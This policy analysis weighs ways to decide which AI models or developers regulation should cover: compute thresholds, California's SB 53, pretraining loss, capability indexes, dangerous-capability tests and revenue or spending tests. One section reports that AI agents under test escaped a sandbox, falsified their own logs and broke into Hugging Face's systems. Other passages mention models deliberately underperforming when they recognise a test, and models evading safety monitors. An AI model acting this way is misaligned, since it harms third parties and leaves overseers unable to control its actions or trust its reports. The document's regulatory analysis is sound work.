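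Whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP wrongly catches a model depends on what it is meant to catch. If the target is models as capable as a typical one trained with 10^26 FLOP, then on the earlier estimates the threshold wrongly catches between eleven and thirteen of CSIS's fifteen models. If the target is models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP when Europe chose its threshold, it wrongly catches few of them, because models have since become more capable per FLOP and a new one trained with 10^25 FLOP is above that level.

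Most developers of the models caught by the thresholds are large. Every model above 10^25 in the table comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and xAI trained two of the three that CSIS counted above 10^26. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so xAI's heavy spending may have pushed them over the threshold without a matching gain in ability. They were still strong models when they came out, so their inefficiency doesn't make them harmless.

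A model can also be risky without being especially capable. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite DeepSeek's models, which were below the American threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar American models. Adjusting the threshold for efficiency would not address that, because the difference comes from how much work a developer puts into safeguards.

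### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, falsified some of their own logs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but OpenAI did not have to report this one.

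A law like SB 53 can fail to cover such a case because the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they aren't frontier models and the reporting duty doesn't apply to them. Or the event may not fit the definition of a critical safety incident, however much compute was used to train the models.

California's officials have not clearly said which reason applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. "Threshold" could refer to compute or to harm. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every hack involving an AI company. That explanation is about the type of incident and doesn't mention compute.

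The law's definition of harm was probably enough by itself to exclude the Hugging Face incident from required reporting. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, developers have to report only death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm that has actually happened, plus deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

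The clause on deception comes closer to applying, since the agents falsified logs. But it excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring that behaviour out, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute this, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Even then, the clause would apply only if the episode had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

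Compute could have been a second obstacle, but there is no evidence either way. OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but has not published the training compute of either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with outside estimates that already put models from OpenAI and xAI above 10^26. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

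The state said the incident was not reportable. Its wording suggests that the reason was the definition of harm, though compute could also have been a factor. A lower compute threshold alone would not have changed the outcome. With a threshold of 10^25, OpenAI's models would very likely have counted as frontier models, but the incident would still have involved no injuries.

Legislators chose the narrow definition. A late amendment to SB 53 limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a much lower bar, and they expected the change to reduce companies' paperwork but make it harder for governments to address future harms.

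Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so nobody knows how officials would have applied it. But it would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, which might have mattered more here than any reporting rule. Explaining the veto, Newsom wrote that rules for only the most expensive and large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on such models but imposes fewer duties than SB 1047.

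Mission Local reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that SB 53 covered none of these cases. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to describe it.

The state could still act after the fact by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can punish a company for a publicly known accident but can't give officials early notice of undisclosed ones.

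### California's review of its own law

In September 2026, before the yearly advice on SB 53's definitions was due to start in 2027, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The agency consulted the emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

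*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to companies, and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

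None of these recommendations names a compute figure or proposes changing the existing one. The closest is the statement that baseline standards should bind "all AI companies". Read literally, this would remove the threshold for the basic duties, and even a two-person start-up would have to pay for independent testing. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", which implies some way of deciding which models are powerful. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) repeats the wording about all developers without resolving this ambiguity.

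The wider incident reporting is directly relevant to the Hugging Face case, but it could work only if the state also settled which developers have to report. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have nothing to report, however the law defined harm. For a developer as efficient as Anthropic says it is, the state would have to change both the definition of harm and the rule for which developers must report.

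### Whether to lower the American line to 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers in the United States, a tenth of the present figure. The strongest argument for the lower threshold is Anthropic's own disclosure, since a threshold of 10^26 misses most of its recent models. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover the Opus 4 series, which used about seven times that much by Nesov's revised guess. However, Anthropic's phrase "considerably less" could describe models above or below 10^25.

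Other critics worry that the current definitions could cover too many models or too few. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, made the best-known objection to Anthropic's figure on 30 November. As reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the rules would reach smaller firms and independent developers, which would find the costs harder to absorb than rich companies. He also said that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times Anthropic's figure.

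Sacks's comparison with leading models seems to overstate the training compute of most models now on the market. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, at most ten times the proposed figure, and even Fable 5 would have used only 30 times that figure on Nesov's assumption. A total of 10^27 FLOP is possible for GPT-4.5 and may describe the next generation better. Nesov guesses that a larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

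His point about costs is sound where the duties are the same for everyone. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million and a run of 10^27 costs $700 million. If compliance costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), it adds 14 percent to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14 percent to the cost of the larger one.

It matters much less if the proposal is limited to large developers, as Anthropic's is. Under SB 53's definition of "large," which is annual revenue above $500 million, the same $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue. A smaller company that crossed the compute threshold but not the revenue one would have only light duties under SB 53, namely short transparency reports and incident reports.

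Independent developers also rarely train at the proposed line of 10^25 FLOP. The start-up Magic, for example, matched much larger open models on private code with about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of that. The companies closest to the line are well-funded Chinese ones. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so at the usual fourfold yearly growth in training runs it would cross 10^25 in about five months. Sacks's worry will become more realistic as cheaper chips let more firms train at that scale, which is a reason to keep a revenue test.

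OpenAI has faced the same complaint. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that the request could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Such motives are possible, but they don't determine whether the threshold is right. Lowering it would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and a revenue test would exempt most of the start-ups Anthropic might want to hold back.

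Bauer-Kahan introduced the proposal in the California Legislature as AB 1 on 7 December, with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place independent evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It also has provisions on critical safety incidents and emergency shutdown. Attorney General Bonta is a co-sponsor, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had already promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January.

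Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, writes that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier labs and that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Whether this answers Sacks depends on who counts as a frontier lab once the threshold is ten times lower. With a revenue test like SB 53's, Mowshowitz would be right about today's companies. Without one, a company with a $7 million training run might have to host resident evaluators, who would probably cost more than the $1 million in the example above.

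A second bill introduced the same day, Josh Becker's SB 27, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that can go into AI research and would let the government set speed limits on new capabilities. Regulators could apply the cap without predicting how capable any model is, but an efficient company would still get more progress out of the same allowance.

Lowering the line to 10^25 FLOP would partly fix the filter. It would cover the efficient models of the large American companies but not the efficient open models. The seven open models compared earlier, six of them Chinese, used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures. One of them, Kimi K2.5, nearly matched GPT-5. To include Kimi K2.5, the line would have to fall to about half of Anthropic's figure, and even then Californian officials might struggle to enforce it against a developer in Beijing.

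The proposed lower line would also work for only a limited time. Nesov thinks methods Anthropic developed in 2026 gave it about three times as much effective compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an equally good model would now take about 10^26, the present American threshold. At the published rates of shared progress, 2.5 to 8 times a year, the requirement would fall to 10^25 FLOP in 13 to 30 months, between early 2028 and the middle of 2029. A developer ten times as efficient as Anthropic could train such a model below the proposed line today.

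## Measuring capability directly

Lowering a compute threshold helps for a while, but a sufficiently efficient developer can still train a capable model below it. Regulators could avoid this by measuring the finished model instead of the training run. Researchers and companies have suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, combining its results on many exams into one index, testing it for particular dangerous skills, or finding how long a task it can finish on its own.

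Any replacement for training compute should be judged by whether it rises with dangerous ability, whether the developer knows it before release, whether an outsider can check it, and how easily a developer can shift the number without changing what the model can do. Training compute follows dangerous ability only loosely but does well on the other three criteria, so a replacement has to follow dangerous ability much more closely to be worth the trouble.

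### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a text is:

loss = average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2.5 and 2 in these examples. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Developers measure loss on text they have kept out of training, because a model may have memorised its training text.

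On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this number to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's abilities come mainly from training a good predictor on a very large amount of text, and that most other techniques make use of the resulting intelligence. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onwards has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training.

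GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

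Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his central proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first one until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for crossing it is a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. Pachocki leaves the first limit and the milestone to be defined by an industry standard.

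Developers might reach such a limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

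Setting a limit on loss addresses part of the efficiency problem. A limit of 0.70 applies equally to two developers, even if one needs only a tenth of the other's compute to reach it. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before RL and release.

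### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most important drawback of using loss is that it doesn't depend on RL. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures, which appear below with a rough check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives its own estimates for the same models on a different scale. The last column converts them to Epoch AI's scale, which sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

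| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index score | Converted from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 141 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 140 |

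The two sets of scores agree to within about two points, so Kaplan's pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of exams. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. The best models were improving by about 13 points a year on the converted scale, so the 22-point gain equals about 20 months of progress that loss didn't measure.

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could finish. By that rule, o3 could handle tasks about five times as long as GPT-4.5. Loss therefore tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", as Kaplan says in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A regulator can conclude that a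 model with a very low loss is strong, but can't exempt a model with a higher loss on the grounds that it must be weak.

The same gap appears over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from work done after pretraining. Pretraining has mattered more again since GPT-5.3.

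The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the measured loss through their training set-up or the format of the test. A developer who wants to stay within a limit needs its loss to look high, and making a model look worse is easier than making it look better. Even when no one intends to cheat, companies' figures aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

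For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(probability) add up to 300 for each. If one developer's software splits the passage into 300 tokens, that developer's model has a loss of 1.00. If the other's splits it into 400, the second model has a loss of 0.75 and seems to have reached the point where OpenAI's models began making mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same loss.

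OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. An outside body could run a secret test of its own on every company's models, but it would need access to the raw pretrained models, which these companies don't release. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposal named no outside checker. OpenAI's trend also rests on a small amount of held-out text, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the curve.

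Loss can also rank two models wrongly on the same text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model gives the right token a 60 percent probability at each of ten positions. It would guess all ten correctly, and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right token 99 percent nine times and 1 percent once, so it gets one token wrong but has a lower loss of 0.47. Over billions of tokens, such effects probably matter little when models differ greatly in strength, but a legal limit has to separate models of similar strength.

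The third drawback is that companies may respond to the limit by improving their models in other ways. A company that can't lower its loss any further can still spend more on RL, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Compute thresholds give developers a similar reason to shift their effort to whatever the law doesn't count.

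These objections are very strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which mentions unspecified "other measurements". The two scientists may therefore disagree mainly about which measurement comes first. Kaplan would combine an index score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results.

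### Combining many exams into one score

A single exam is a poor basis for a law because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Its index gets around the problem by linking exams of different difficulty. The underlying equation, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − exam's difficulty))

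Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals an exam's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The slope measures how sharply the exam separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The published version used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 exams, about a fifth of the possible model-exam pairs.

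Suppose the fit has already given an easy exam a difficulty of 1.0 and a hard exam a difficulty of 2.5, both with a slope of 2 (invented values). A new model scores 90 percent on the easy exam and 27 percent on the hard one. Reversing the curve gives:

capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

The easy exam implies a capability of 1.0 + 2.20 ÷ 2 = 2.10, and the hard exam implies 2.5 − 0.99 ÷ 2 = 2.00. The best overall fit is about 2.02, nearer the hard exam's estimate because that exam's curve is steeper at this capability, which makes its score more informative. On the scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, this model would score about 135.

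The index uses models that took both exams to measure how much harder the hard exam is than the easy one. It can then compare an old model that took only the easy exam with a recent one that took only the hard exam, and so cover several generations of models.

The index tracks general ability fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can finish), compared with a median of 62 percent for the individual exams with enough data. Developers can also calculate it before release, since they already run most of these exams on their finished models. Outsiders can repeat the exams once the model is public, or earlier if the company gives them access.

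Saturation still makes the score less reliable for the strongest models. With a slope of 2, improving from 50 to 51 percent on an exam adds about half a point to a model's index score. Improving from 98 to 99 percent adds more than eight points, although the difference may be one question in a hundred. When an exam is too hard, nearly every model scores near zero, and the fit probably overestimates the exam's difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic uses the index in its safety policy, reports that most exams were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

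Uncertainty in capability scores also matters when a model is close to a legal threshold. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a threshold at 155 would fall near the middle of the interval. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the three leading models in Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 166, 164 and 162, a range narrower than Gemini's interval.

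Contamination, in which exam questions or close copies get into the training data, raises scores without adding ability. Companies may also train for an exam on purpose or publish only their good results. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running some exams itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for training aimed at the exams, which open-weight developers seem to do more aggressively than other developers.

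Companies now want high test scores because customers read them. If a high score brought legal duties, a company near the threshold would prefer a slightly lower one, and could get it by limiting the model's reasoning time or giving it poorer tools. A regulator would therefore have to set the test conditions itself.

The index is also too broad to catch some dangers. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low overall while being very capable in its own field. GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics version of the index with 170, but its software engineering score of 164 trailed Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI also has a separate cybersecurity index, which includes some exams that the general index leaves out. A model that could help design toxins but do little else would score very low on all of these indexes.

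Capability scores are awkward to use in a statute because their scales change. Epoch AI refits every score when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Such changes can be large. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a commercial index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that has had three named versions since 2024 and at least five other changes of scale under an unchanged name. Median ratios between the same models' scores before and after a change of scale ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. The order of models was much more stable. When the researchers fitted their own scale to the same exams, its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with each version of the commercial index.

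A law could define its threshold by a reference model ("at least as capable as GPT-5 on the current index") instead of a number. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale to track prices, offers a way to keep the comparison fair over time. It anchors the scale on exams with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and enough spread in recent models' scores, which excludes exams that no longer distinguish those models.

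A capability threshold only needs a measure that puts models in the right order, so it avoids another common complaint, that the units of such measures mean nothing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, like degrees of temperature. This is a real problem for measuring the speed of progress. But stretching or squeezing the scale moves the threshold along with the models, so the same models stay above it.

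### Tests of dangerous skills

Companies test directly for the few abilities that concern lawmakers. A dangerous-capability test gives a model part of a harmful task or a safe substitute for it. Testers might ask detailed troubleshooting questions about growing viruses, have an AI agent try to break into a deliberately vulnerable network, or compare how far novices get in a laboratory with and without the model's help.

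Company safety frameworks use the results of capability tests to decide what protections a model needs. For each danger, a framework describes a level of ability and the protections the company will have in place once a model reaches it, such as stronger security for the model's weights. A company can apply these protections without being sure that a model has reached the level. In May 2025 Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its level for help with weapons such as biological ones. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company still chooses its own levels and tests.

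Frameworks also have to specify when to test. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for a round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, plus one every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A company can use effective compute this way because it knows its own efficiency and a wrong estimate only changes the date of a test.

Direct capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is concerned with, but a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it is safe. If a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05). A model with that success rate would be useful to an attacker who can try a thousand times.

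Testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. The model may refuse, lack a tool that a determined criminal would build, or stop too early. Google DeepMind has let outside testers turn down a model's safety filters or switch them off. Testers without such access partly measure how often the model refuses, and people may later find ways around those refusals. Good elicitation takes skilled staff and weeks of work, so a company can lower its result by trying less hard.

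A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then do badly on purpose or behave better than it would in use. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls towards 0.68, and the main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. Test results would therefore become less reliable at about the point where a limit might first apply. This problem affects pretraining loss much less, because a raw pretrained model only predicts text and is trained directly to do that well.

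Such tests also cost too much to run on every model, which is the case for keeping compute as a first filter.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete without help, which is a more general ability than a single dangerous skill. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

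For instance, if a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks (invented figures), the usual S-shaped curve, drawn against the logarithm of task length, puts its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, at two hours. On the same curve, it has a 6 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, but with 20 independent tries it would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. The 50 percent mark is a convention, and a law aimed at a danger where one success is enough would need to use a much lower success rate.

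Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A horizon is easier for legislators to understand than an index score because it is expressed in hours of skilled work. It is also a sensible warning sign for AI that speeds up its own development, since AI development consists largely of long software tasks, but it provides little information about capabilities in biology.

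Time horizons become harder to measure as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure at the time. Longer tasks cost more because METR pays people to do them. Paying two people $100 an hour each to do 100 tasks of 27 hours would cost $540,000. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and an equivalent set of tasks will cost $5.4 million. A law with a 40-hour threshold would work only as long as someone kept paying for tasks well beyond 40 hours.

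### Which measures remove the efficiency gap

A measure removes the efficiency gap if it gives equally capable models the same value, however much compute each developer used. It only hides the gap if it appears to measure the resulting capability but leaves out part of what made one developer's model better. The table applies this test alongside the four questions.

| Measure | Follows dangerous ability? | Known before release? | Can outsiders check it? | Main ways to game it | Efficiency gap |
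|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, before training | Yes, from chip and cloud records | Distillation, where the law doesn't count the parent model | Leaves it in full |
| Pretraining loss | Partly; misses RL | Yes, after pretraining | Not yet; each company uses its own text | Token size, test format, moving effort to RL | Removes it for pretraining, hides it for RL |
| Combined index | General ability well, special dangers poorly | Yes, once training ends | After release, or with early access | Training for the exams, or testing under poor conditions | Removes most of it |
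| Dangerous-capability tests | Most directly | Yes, but late | Only with deep access | Weak elicitation | Removes it for the tested skill |
| Time horizon | Long software tasks | Yes, but late | Only with access and costly tasks | Weak elicitation | Removes it for the tested tasks |

Suppose two developers each have a model with a loss of 0.90, but one developer is good at RL and adds 22 index points after pretraining, while the other adds 10. A limit on loss would treat the two models the same. Distillation probably creates the same problem, because a small model can learn to solve problems from a larger model's answers without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text.

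The index is much better than training compute at treating equally capable models equally. When frontier models were gaining about 13 points a year, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the seven-point interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 in effective compute. Efficiency among models with the same training compute likely varies by a factor of about 13. An index threshold would therefore have sorted most models by general ability more accurately than a compute threshold does, including the Claude models that McCandlish put below 10^26 FLOP. However, the interval covers only statistical error, and a company could make its model look more capable than it was by training it for the exams.

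Dangerous-capability tests introduce a different gap between developers, in how well they test their models. Suppose a law applies to models that succeed at some task more than half the time, and two companies have models that could both succeed 60 percent of the time. One company's testers work hard and get 55 percent, so the law applies to its model. The other's testers get 30 percent, so its model is exempt. Coverage then depends on a company's skill at testing instead of its skill at training, unless the same outside team tests every model with the same effort.

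A threshold based on effective compute also only hides the efficiency gap between developers, because outsiders have to infer effective compute from test scores. A threshold based on training spending doesn't solve the problem either, because an efficient developer spends less to reach the same capability.

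## Regulating the developer instead of the model

Lawmakers could also choose which companies to regulate rather than which models, using a feature such as revenue or research budget. The law would then cover every model those companies trained, whether it took 10^24 FLOP or 10^27.

Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI developers instead of individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Ball, who also criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional, later worked at the White House and then joined OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change once it ships. They think AI developers are more like banks, whose products change constantly and where a failure in procedures can make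 a safe product risky overnight. Many banking rules therefore depend on the size of the bank.

A company-based rule would avoid some awkward questions about counting. Under a compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether a training run that failed and restarted counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a new model trained below the threshold should be covered if the developer used a better architecture discovered by a covered model, and they expect different states to give different answers. Regulators also have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. With a company-based rule, they could ask for regular reports on everything the company trains or uses.

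Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from theft. Or it might have a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

### What to measure about a company

#### Revenue

California, New York and Illinois already use a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but only in addition to their compute thresholds. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the figure at $100 million. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, cite proposals with cutoffs of $5 million in Colorado and $100 billion in Texas. They think $5 million is too low, and suggest that lawmakers might borrow the $550 billion cutoff in a federal antitrust bill about large online platforms.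 Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion, roughly 1/22 of the Texas cutoff, so that cutoff would have exempted Anthropic in 2026.

Appenzeller and Perault wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in the kind of start-up that a high revenue test would exempt, and they say openly that they aim to protect such companies. Their main argument is that nobody can reliably say what a model cost. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, the result could be counted as costing either $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that DeepSeek spent less than $1,000 on the final training run for a small model built from Meta's Llama and R1's answers, while the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion.

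This is a good argument against tests based on a model's cost regardless of who develops it. But revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. Revenue or staff numbers suit a law meant to spare small businesses. A law against misuse should be based on what models can do, since a company may have a dangerous model before it has any customers.

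#### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending matters for new companies, which may have billions from investors but no revenue from the year before.

This figure roughly corresponds to the American compute threshold for a typical company. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. At 90 percent, a company that spends $1 billion on one model would have about $100 million left for the final run, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

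Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold. Recent spending gives little support for this. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A developer whose spending quadruples each year will go from a tenth of the threshold to crossing it in about 20 months. A threshold of $1 billion would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer.

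#### Total compute

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a test of total compute. Besides its threshold for models, it required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, a speed that takes just over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Many owners of AI chips don't develop frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. A test based on chip ownership would therefore cover cloud companies that only rent out their chips, and miss developers that rent all of theirs. Lawmakers would instead need to count the compute a company uses to develop models, whoever owns the chips.

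#### The share that goes to research

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies publish how they divide their compute. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for research that makes its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. They want to use these figures to check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down.

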